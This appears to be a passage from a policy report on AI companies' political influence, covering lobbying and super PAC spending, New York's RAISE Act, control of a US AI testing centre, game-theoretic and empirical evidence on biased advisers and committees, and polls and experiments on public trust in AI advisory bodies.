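Federal disclosures show that AI companies are spending more on lobbying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) reports that 11 large technology and AI companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of the year, an increase of 10 per cent.

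These figures leave out most of the companies that use AI, many of which also lobby on it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) instead counts what lobbying firms earned from AI-related work for any client, and puts the total at almost $130 million for 2025.

The filings omit some lobbying because a person who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client does not have to register. D'Este and colleagues found that when potential "shadow lobbyists" of this kind join a lobbying firm, its revenue rises by 10 to 20 per cent, about as much as when a typical registered lobbyist joins.

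A more serious gap is that companies must disclose which subjects they lobbied on and which bodies they contacted, but not what they asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards, and that its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. A company's filing would look much the same whether it wanted stricter safety standards or none.

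### Election spending

AI companies' backers spent $79 million across 68 seats in the 2026 congressional elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is far more than those three companies spent on lobbying that year. The backers spent the money through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

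Of the two main networks, Leading the Future favours light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, while Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Public First's spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

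Some of the donors also have more direct routes to policymakers. Andreessen was among the first appointees to the president's science council and helps lead the Federal Reserve's task force. Brockman signed the White House accord. A count of only advisory seats or only election money would miss some of these ties.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have helped keep a critic out of Congress, but it didn't get a supporter of light regulation nominated instead.

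White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that in the general election the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the vote. AI groups had spent money on six of those nine losing campaigns, but the largest failure was in Ohio, where cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million. Most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a bad year for their party, so the results are weak evidence of how effective AI money would be in an ordinary election.

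Competitive races are also a poor guide to what the donors wanted. Sledge found shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Stan reports that Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Candidates who are certain to win don't need the help, and White thinks such donations buy or reward loyalty and make the donors' record of picking winners look better.

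### What political money buys

An experiment supports White's explanation. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom were campaign donors. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the attendees were donors, and told the rest only that they were local constituents. Senior officials were more than three times as likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors.

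It is less clear whether access changes votes. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and congressional votes in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three quarters of the cases, contributions had no significant effect or seemed to work against the donor. Votes may be the wrong measure, however, because a legislator can help a donor more by changing a clause or letting a bill die in committee.

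Lobbying can be worth the money even when its effect is small. Karam Kang (2016) studied lobbying on US energy policy and estimated that it changed a proposal's chance of becoming law only very slightly. The average return on companies' lobbying spending was still more than 130 per cent, because the policies were worth so much to them.

Evidence of harm to the public is mostly indirect. In research described by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, International Monetary Fund economists found that mortgage lenders that lobbied more before the 2008 crisis also made riskier loans, and that more borrowers fell behind on payments in the areas where these lenders operated. Lobbying may have protected reckless lending, but reckless lenders also had more reason to lobby.

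### Company money in research

In ten of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, interviewees named academic capture as an important channel. In an early study, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities. More than half of those who worked on AI ethics, and whose funding they could trace, had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004.

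Such counts are evidence of dependence, but not that it changes anyone's conclusions. Medicine has better evidence because hundreds of trials test similar products under different sponsors. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that company-sponsored drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. There seems to be no comparable review of AI policy research, and one would be difficult to do because two papers on AI liability, unlike two trials of a blood pressure drug, rarely address the same question.

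The measured evidence concerns which topics researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from leading developers and universities. The companies' research increasingly focused on testing and aligning models before release, and paid less attention to what happens afterwards in areas such as medical advice, persuasion and copyright. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in research on social media. Half of the papers they studied in top journals had industry ties, most of them undisclosed, and those papers tended to focus less on the effects of a platform's overall design.

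Companies have an innocent reason for this pattern, since they can test their own models before release and outsiders usually can't. But officials who rely on the literature will still know more about how a model behaves in the laboratory than in a hospital. That can influence policy even if every paper is honest and correct.

### New York's RAISE Act, from bill to law

The RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, changed in an unusually visible way between its passage and its final form. The first version, from March 2025, required developers of the most capable models to hire outside auditors every year, but the sponsors dropped that requirement before both houses passed the bill in June. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill in exchange for the legislature's promise to amend it afterwards, as New York practice allows. She had first proposed replacing most of the text with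 language from SB 53, the narrower California law that followed SB 1047.

| | New York bill as passed, June 2025 | California's SB 53, September 2025 | New York law as agreed, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
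| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| New oversight office | No | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

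Carpenter's test first requires an account of what the public interest demanded. The bill as passed is a reasonable starting point, because elected legislators approved it by large majorities after months of debate. But a defender of the final law could argue that similar rules in two large states also benefit the public by reducing what developers spend on lawyers, and that an office with its own staff will protect people better than a large fine a court may never impose. Neither account is obviously wrong, so the first part of the test is only partly met.

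The second part is whether policy shifted toward what the industry wanted. It plainly did on the release ban and the fines. The deadline for incident reports didn't move, and the new office was an addition developers had no obvious reason to want. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final law but repeated that they would prefer a federal one.

There is plenty of evidence that companies acted against New York's RAISE Act. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, opposed the bill and paid for online advertisements against it. In November 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul had decided whether to sign it, the super PAC Leading the Future named the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, as its first target. Other legislators very likely saw this as a warning.

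It is much harder to show that these efforts caused the change. Hochul may have wanted to match California anyway. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gave a governor a reason to prefer a text that another state was already defending. New York's lobbying filings list the clients, the bills and the officials contacted, but like federal filings they don't show what wording lobbyists requested. The evidence is consistent with weak capture but doesn't prove it. It counts heavily against strong capture, because New Yorkers got incident reports and an oversight office that they would not otherwise have had.

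Claims about other state bills often don't establish what caused the outcome. The Revolving Door Project says that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill to limit children's access to AI chatbots, "due to opposition by the AI industry". Two trade groups that work with OpenAI did lobby against it. Newsom said the bill was so broad that it might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, and he signed a different law on companion chatbots the same day. The veto alone doesn't show whether he deferred to the industry or agreed with its argument.

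### Governments that resisted

A fair count of capture has to include the times when companies lobbied unsuccessfully. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Several of the largest technology companies had lobbied for the provision, but Anthropic had opposed it, so the vote was a defeat for much of the industry but not all of it.

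Regulators have also acted against individual developers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about a month, and brought it back after adding privacy information and an age check. The authority was the first in the West to block the industry's most popular product, which is evidence that it had not been captured.

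Regulators who resist industry pressure sometimes give way later. In July 2025, dozens of European companies asked the European Commission for a two-year pause in the AI Act, and the Commission's spokesperson publicly refused. Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, and in 2026 governments and the European Parliament agreed to move most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, a delay of about 16 months compared with the 24 that companies had wanted. The Commission also had a practical reason, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. But people from companies and consultancies made up more than half of the committee writing those standards. If they had any part in making the standards late, the practical reason is hard to separate from the industry's influence.

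### Who controls the government's AI testers

Politicians, rather than industry, seem to be gaining control of the US government's own centre for testing AI models. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, says that the centre has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

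That fits an earlier account. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. Both stories rely on unnamed sources, but they describe a change in the same direction.

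Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the administration would politicise decisions about issues such as bioweapons, and that the centre's findings could be softened to please the technology industry. The evidence for the first fear is much stronger. Politicians chose the new reporting line, and nothing in either story shows that a company asked for it. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That could be self-interested, since a respected federal tester would strengthen the case for overriding state laws, but it suggests that OpenAI did not want the centre to be weak.

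The silence doesn't clearly help American developers either. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. This gave DeepSeek's American rivals free publicity. Some people expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more funding. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

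The industry could still benefit indirectly. A centre with so little money depends on developers for access to models and for much of its technical knowledge, and its new superiors work alongside a task force that has promised to stay in close touch with the same companies. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Congress could learn more by requesting the unpublished reports and the dates when the White House and the developers saw each draft. If a finding became milder after a developer complained, that would be evidence of industry influence. If the White House softened the finding unasked because it wanted good news about American AI, the developer would benefit just as much, but the change would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

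## How membership changes the quality of advice

Members of an advisory body write its advice themselves, whereas a developer that gets an official test report softened spoils advice that someone else wrote. A minister who asks a chip maker how much to spend on public computing should expect a high answer. The minister may still learn something from it, and may learn more if someone with other interests sits on the same panel. Economists have modelled both possibilities, and researchers have looked for the effects in committees that judge drugs and research grants.

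### One adviser who wants more

The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An adviser knows a number that an official needs, but the two want different decisions. Suppose the adviser is a chip maker and the number is the right amount to spend on computing, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 billion. The official wants to spend exactly that amount, and the chip maker wants to spend b billion dollars more. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and the amount they wanted, so large gaps are much worse than small ones. The chip maker can report any number without penalty, and the official can't check it.

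Suppose b is 0.1, or $100 million. If the official believed any figure the chip maker gave, the chip maker would add $100 million to the truth. The official would expect this and subtract $100 million, the chip maker would add more, and exact figures would soon carry no information. The chip maker can still be credible if it says only whether the number is below or above 0.3. The official then picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65.

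The line falls at 0.3 because a chip maker who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65. If it sees a lower number it prefers 0.15, and if it sees a higher one it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. If the line were at 0.5, the official would choose 0.25 or 0.75. A chip maker who saw 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would falsely say "above".

With two possible messages, the line between them is at 0.5 − 2b, where b is the chip maker's bias. A larger bias lowers the line until, at b = 0.25, it reaches zero and the chip maker can say nothing credible. A smaller bias allows finer distinctions, so at b = 0.05 there can be three ranges.

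At b = 0.1, even the crude message cuts the official's average squared error from 0.083, the figure with no advice, to 0.031. The official would do better still by letting the chip maker decide, since it would overspend by 0.1 every time, for a squared error of 0.01. This counts against the view that companies should advise but never decide. But the result depends on the official knowing how large the bias is. If b were really 0.3, handing over the decision would give an error of 0.09, which is worse than deciding with no advice.

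### Adding another adviser

*A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, extends the model to two advisers who both know the number and speak in turn. If both want to spend too much, the official does no better consulting both than listening only to the less biased one. If one wants to spend too much and the other too little, consulting both always helps.

Suppose a taxpayers' group wants to spend $100 million less than the right amount. The official announces that the chip maker's figure will stand unless the group proposes a cut of more than $200 million. Say the right amount is $500 million, so the group wants $400 million. If the chip maker truthfully says $500 million, the group can only propose less than $300 million, which is further from $400 million than $500 million is, so it proposes nothing. If the chip maker instead says $600 million, the group can propose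 just under $400 million, which is almost exactly what it wants. The chip maker then gets about $100 million less than if it had told the truth.

The official's rule fails when the right amount is below about $200 million, because nobody can propose a negative amount. Above that, the official learns the right amount even though neither adviser is honest by nature. A second chip maker would have had no reason to object to the $600 million.

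The model implies that when all the firms on a panel want the same thing, such as lighter duties for developers, the sixth firm adds no more than the second did. But firms that agree on one question may disagree on another. A panel with both JPMorgan and OpenAI would advise an official well on liability for faulty models, where their interests conflict, but much less well on employee monitoring.

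Unlike the advisers in the model, real advisers rarely know the whole answer, and firms with the same bias may know different parts of it. One developer, for example, may have seen an attack that another has not. If six firms make independent errors with a typical size of 0.2, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error to about 0.08. Averaging does not reduce a shared bias of 0.1, however many firms join. Errors also make it harder to tell a lie from a mistake. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, looked for results that hold when advisers observe the facts imperfectly. In those results, the official never learns the full truth but still does best with advisers whose biases are small and in opposite directions.

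Officials can also check some claims. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one in which advisers can hide evidence but cannot lie about it. An official can then treat silence as bad news. The developer with the best safety results publishes them, the next best publishes to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on, until only the developer with the worst results has a reason to keep quiet. This works only if the official knows the results exist, but developers decide which tests to run.

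Finally, the official in the model knows each adviser's bias. Canada has published no register of its AI council members' holdings, so outsiders, at least, have to guess at the members' biases. But advisers on a standing body have a reason not to exaggerate that is missing from the model, since they may need the minister's trust next year.

### Company ties and votes on drugs

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether a drug is safe or effective, and it keeps records of their financial ties. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used those records to compare members' interests with their votes, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. The study reports odds, meaning the chance of a vote for the drug's sponsor divided by the chance of a vote against. The last column shows what those odds mean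 when a member without ties would be equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to no ties | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The difference between ties to one firm and ties to several fits Krishna and Morgan's result, since a member paid by both the sponsor and its rival has interests on both sides. Scientists whom many firms want to hire may also depend less on any one of them. Ties to competitors cancel out when the question is about one company's product, but not when the competitors share an interest in the answer. A professor who consults for four AI developers is therefore not necessarily safe to appoint, because all four share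 an interest in whether developers should pay for audits.

Pham-Kanter's result is not settled. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, whose journal published the study, two earlier studies had found no significant link between members' ties and their votes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive link under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict and a significant negative one under a broader definition. An earlier version of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, found stronger evidence that votes varied with expertise and with ties to advocacy groups.

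None of these studies shows that members with ties voted wrongly. A company may hire a scientist who already thinks well of its drug, and the drug may be good. *Experts and Financial Ties*, by Kyle and Camara, tried to separate skill from bias with a statistical model of voting. Advisers with industry ties published more, won more government grants and were more likely to vote for a drug. They were also more skilled, by the model's estimate. Removing the ties would have changed the chance of a vote for a drug only slightly.

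Cooper and Golec also studied a law that in effect excluded members with conflicts of interest. The average expertise of committee members fell sharply afterwards, and members voted for approval more often, which is the opposite of what one would expect if company money had been buying those votes. Other things may have changed at the same time, but the loss of expertise is a real drawback, and AI panels would probably face it too because so many AI researchers work for developers or take their money.

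The clearest sign of bias at FDA advisory committees comes from members of the public who speak at meetings but have no vote. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence of bias among committee members. However, public speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. For a government setting up an advisory council, preventing companies from filling the witness list may therefore matter more than balancing the membership.

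People appointed to represent an affected group don't necessarily have interests opposed to industry's either. FDA drug committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, identified the advocacy groups of representatives who served at 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group funded by drug companies. At 11 per cent, at least one was active in a group funded by the sponsor of the drug under review. The study doesn't test whether these ties affected anyone's vote. But a government that appoints a teachers' union to offset the AI companies would want to know whether those companies fund the union's work, such as a training academy.

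### Reviewers who know the field

To measure the quality of advice, researchers need to know which decisions turned out well, and votes for a company don't show that. The best example of a study that does this is *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), which examined the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Committees of scientists there score grant applications, including some from people in their own specialities. Li found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area.

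Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a 2013 draft, adapts Crawford and Sobel's model to explain how to distinguish a reviewer's expertise from bias. A biased reviewer improves the chances of every application in their field, good or bad, while an expert reviewer improves the chances of good applications and reduces those of bad ones.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so comparing applicants with and without such a reviewer would have been misleading. The committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

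Li also had to judge the applications that the NIH turned down. Applicants often submit nearly finished work and publish it whether or not they get the grant, so she matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications to later papers and counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

In the draft, each additional permanent member from the applicant's area raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, as much as a moderate improvement in the application's quality would have. But committees with such members were also better at identifying strong applications. Excluding these members would have lowered the average quality of funded research by around 3 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). The published article says the benefits of expertise only "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so a somewhat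 stronger bias could have reversed the result.

An NIH reviewer usually has an intellectual preference rather than a financial stake in the outcome. An executive whose company would pay for an audit rule has more to lose from giving honest advice. Citations measure what other scientists find useful, which may itself favour established fields. Li warned that a field where insiders favour one another can put off newcomers, and a count of citations to existing applicants misses people who never applied.

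### Do mixed groups judge better?

The simplest argument for mixed membership is that members' errors can cancel out. Suppose AI will change 50 per cent of the jobs in some industry, and two engineers estimate 54 and 56 per cent. Their average is off by 5 points. A union official who estimates 38 is further off than either engineer, but brings the average of the three to about 49. If the third member is instead an engineer who estimates 62, the individual error is just as large as the official's, but the average rises to about 57. A new member therefore helps most when their errors are in the opposite direction from the group's, even if those errors are larger.

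Groups don't simply average their members' estimates, and most tests of diversity have found small effects. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined more than 2,600 results from 615 reports. Diversity in demographics, job background and ways of thinking each correlated positively with performance, but the average correlations were below 0.1, so each explained less than 1 per cent of the variation between teams. The link was somewhat stronger for creative and research work, as Wallrich explains in Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive*. Writing AI policy is more like that kind of work than like a routine task, but even there the effects are modest.

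Studies of how women's membership affects committee decisions have produced conflicting results. Li (2011), in *Gender Bias in NIH Peer Review*, found that women got slightly worse scores than men with similar records, and that having women on the panel reduced the gap. *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) had a stronger test, because Italy and Spain chose the evaluators for professorships by lot. Across 100,000 applications, having more women on the committee increased neither the number nor the quality of the women who qualified. Men on the committees became less favourable to female candidates once a woman joined.

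*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), by Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, examined millions of edits to Wikipedia and found that articles written by a balanced mix of left-leaning and right-leaning editors were of higher quality than articles written by like-minded editors. The difference was clearest for articles on politics but also appeared in those on science. The editors chose what to work on, so better articles may have attracted a wider range of people. Wikipedia also has strict rules about sources, which give opponents a way to settle arguments that a council may lack.

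Adding a member with relevant knowledge doesn't ensure that the group uses it. In experiments on "hidden profiles", researchers divide the facts among a group's members so that the group can find the right answer only by combining them. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 such studies in 2012. Groups talked mostly about what everyone already knew, and were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Similarly, a nurse on a council of engineers may be the only member who knows that a sepsis alert misfires on leukaemia patients, and the others may move on before it comes up.

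### The case for a small panel of experts

A government might still prefer a few specialists, many of them from industry. Very few people have trained a frontier model, and most of them work for a handful of companies. A small group can meet within a day, while a council of 22 takes weeks to assemble and longer to agree. Developers may also refuse to discuss an unreleased model or an unfixed security flaw with people who might disclose the details, some of which would help attackers. These advantages are serious, particularly when officials have only days to respond to a dangerous discovery.

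Technical depth has the most evidence behind it. Li's result and the fall in expertise that Cooper and Golec found both suggest that excluding everyone with an interest makes advice worse. But most voting members of FDA committees work at universities, hospitals or government agencies, and none votes on behalf of the company whose drug is under review. The company's staff present their data and answer questions, and others evaluate the data, as on the Digital Health Advisory Committee. So a government can use developers' knowledge without giving them most of the seats.

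Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, provide some evidence that questioning presenters is worth the time, which also bears on the argument from speed. They used transcripts of FDA committee meetings from 2007 to 2020 to build a statistical model of how members learn and vote, then estimated how often each of 15 committees would reach the right recommendation under different rules. In the model, almost eliminating discussion lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in eight of the committees, even though members had the studies before the meeting. Halving the discussion time generally reduced accuracy too.

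In the model, the researchers also replaced the members with government scientists or with experts from the ten leading research institutions. Accuracy often rose a little, but not in every committee. This mildly supports seeking out top experts, and suggests that the time a panel has may matter more than its exact membership. Accuracy here means being right according to the model, since the researchers did not check which drugs later harmed patients. The committees' discussions also lasted hours, so the study can't show whether an AI panel needs two weeks or six months. A panel may finish quickly because its members agree, and in Krishna and Morgan's model an official learns very little from agreement between advisers with the same interest.

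The argument from secrecy is more about how a panel meets than who is on it. A union official can sign a confidentiality agreement or get a security clearance, and a developer may have more to fear from a competitor on the panel than from a nurse. Secrecy also has drawbacks. In 1993, members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that old transcripts of their meetings existed and would be made public. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). Members became more inclined to conform, as defenders of secrecy would predict, but they also prepared more thoroughly, and the second effect seemed larger. The Fed publishes its transcripts after five years, a delay that would also protect most technical secrets about an AI model.

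### How to study an AI advisory body

All this evidence comes from outside AI. No study appears to link the membership of an AI advisory body to the quality of the policy that followed. Comparing industry-heavy councils with balanced ones would not show whether membership made the difference, because governments tend to appoint people they expect to agree with them. A government that wants light rules may appoint more executives, but it would have written light rules anyway.

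Random assignment would avoid this problem. Researchers could recruit developers, business users, union officials, nurses and academics, and assign them by lot to either developer-only or mixed panels. Each panel would get the same documents and answer the same questions about past cases whose outcomes are known but not famous. For example, panels could judge whether a hospital should have switched on a particular prediction tool, given what its managers knew when they bought it. They could also forecast events, such as how many safety incidents developers will report under New York's law in a year. Where a recommendation has no right answer, lawyers could look for loopholes in it without knowing which panel wrote it.

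If panels of developers got 70 per cent of 40 questions right and mixed panels got 80 per cent, a study comparing them would need at least eight panels of each kind to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, and more if panels of the same kind varied a lot. Members should also vote privately before the discussion, because comparing their accuracy before and after would show whether they had learned anything from one another.

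An experiment can't reproduce the lobbying around a real council, so researchers would need to follow real councils too. Many US states have set up AI task forces or councils, and where a law fixes the seats, one sometimes stays empty for months after a member resigns. Researchers could compare a council's recommendations with and without its labour member, which would be fairer than comparing states, provided the member didn't resign over the policy. The councils would have to keep transcripts and record votes, as the FDA's committees do.

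Researchers would also have to judge the advice separately from the policy. Canen and Iaryczower report that the FDA has followed its committees fully in 84 per cent of cases and partly in another 10 per cent. In 2025, however, it went against three of seven committee votes (McKenzie, 2026, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). Ministers have no habit of following an AI council, so a study that looked only at the final law could mistake ignored advice for bad advice. Researchers would also need the government's draft from before the council reported.

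The experiment would cost $144,000 in fees for sixteen panels of nine people, with each person paid $500 a day for two days. That is well below the cost of Climate Assembly UK.

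## How membership changes public trust

Few people will read what an advisory body recommends, so if its membership affects public trust in a policy, it does so through what people hear about who took part. Opinion polls are a poor guide to this effect because they record what people already think of AI companies and regulators. An experiment can measure it by showing similar groups of people the same decision and changing only who made it or advised on it.

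### What the polls measure

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September by the nonpartisan Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent had "not so much" trust in them or none at all. The survey also found that 86 per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, while 9 per cent opposed it.

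These answers don't show how many people believe the industry controls its regulators. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question survey from 13 November about major AI companies, has the same limitation. Someone may rate the leaders as untrustworthy because of how chatbots treat children and have no view on what the companies get from Congress.

Navigator Research, a project run by Democratic polling firms, came closest to asking about industry capture. Its *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) describes a national survey from April in which people could pick up to three industries that had too much influence over US politics. Of those surveyed, 34 per cent picked tech and AI companies, behind the 40 per cent who picked oil and gas companies. Because people could pick only three, the share who think AI companies have too much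 influence is probably higher.

In the August report, 65 per cent of respondents agreed that AI chief executives belong to a "corrupt elite", but that survey covered only battleground congressional districts. The statement also accused the executives of profiting from addictive products and manipulating politics, so people who agreed may have had only one of these charges in mind.

When pollsters ask who should regulate AI, the answer depends heavily on the options they offer. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, people picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate it. Independent experts from outside government and the industry came first with 48 per cent, a new federal agency came second with 33 per cent, and AI companies got 21 per cent. Yet in a Fox News poll of voters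 in December 2025, the tech industry came first with 28 per cent, just ahead of state governments and Congress.

Party bias is an unlikely explanation, because a Democratic and a Republican firm run Fox's polls together. The industry, the states, Congress and the president account for 89 per cent of the Fox answers, so at most 11 per cent could have named independent experts. Some of the voters who chose the industry may have wanted somebody who understands the technology.

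Many people may have no settled view about whom to trust with AI. In March and April 2025, the research institute RAND asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above" (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The researchers treat this as having no opinion, but it could also mean that respondents distrusted every option.

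Neither American party can add much credibility to an advisory body. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll of adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a non-partisan research organisation. Few people thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In every country, people on average agreed that "AI requires regulation". When respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical rules in an experiment, what a rule was for mattered more to them than who ran it. Rules that put safety before innovation had a lead of 12 percentage points, while rules run by governments led rules run by companies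 by only about three. Brazilians slightly preferred rules run by companies. For AI at work, respondents in the seven countries combined had no clear preference between rules run by governments and rules run by companies.

Polls can also overstate how much people value taking part, because respondents can agree that the public should have a say without giving anything up. TechRound's *Public don't trust tech companies, report finds* describes an Opinium survey of more than 2,000 British adults, in which 52 per cent wanted public involvement before AI enters public services. But in the German experiments in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, more than 3,000 participants compared algorithms for policing and health care, and they were willing to give up stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness.

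### The same decision from a different panel

The best-known experiment on membership tested the effect of including women. *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy* (Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, 2018) describes giving a representative sample of Americans an invented newspaper article about a state legislative committee reviewing its sexual harassment policies. The eight-member committee was either all male or balanced between men and women, and it either raised or lowered the penalties.

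Readers rated the process as fairer, trusted the institution more and were more willing to go along with the decision when the committee was balanced. This was true whichever way the committee decided, and among both Republicans and Democrats. It also held when another group read about penalties for mistreating farm animals, a subject on which women have no special stake.

Studies in other countries have found similar results. Kao, Lust and colleagues, in *Female Representation and Legitimacy*, found that women's presence on a committee made people see it as more legitimate in Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, in *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies about local councils. Respondents preferred a gender-balanced council to an all-male one, even when a quota had produced the balance. This is mildly encouraging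 for reserved seats on AI councils, but women are half the population, and other people may not see a seat for nurses or translators as equally fair.

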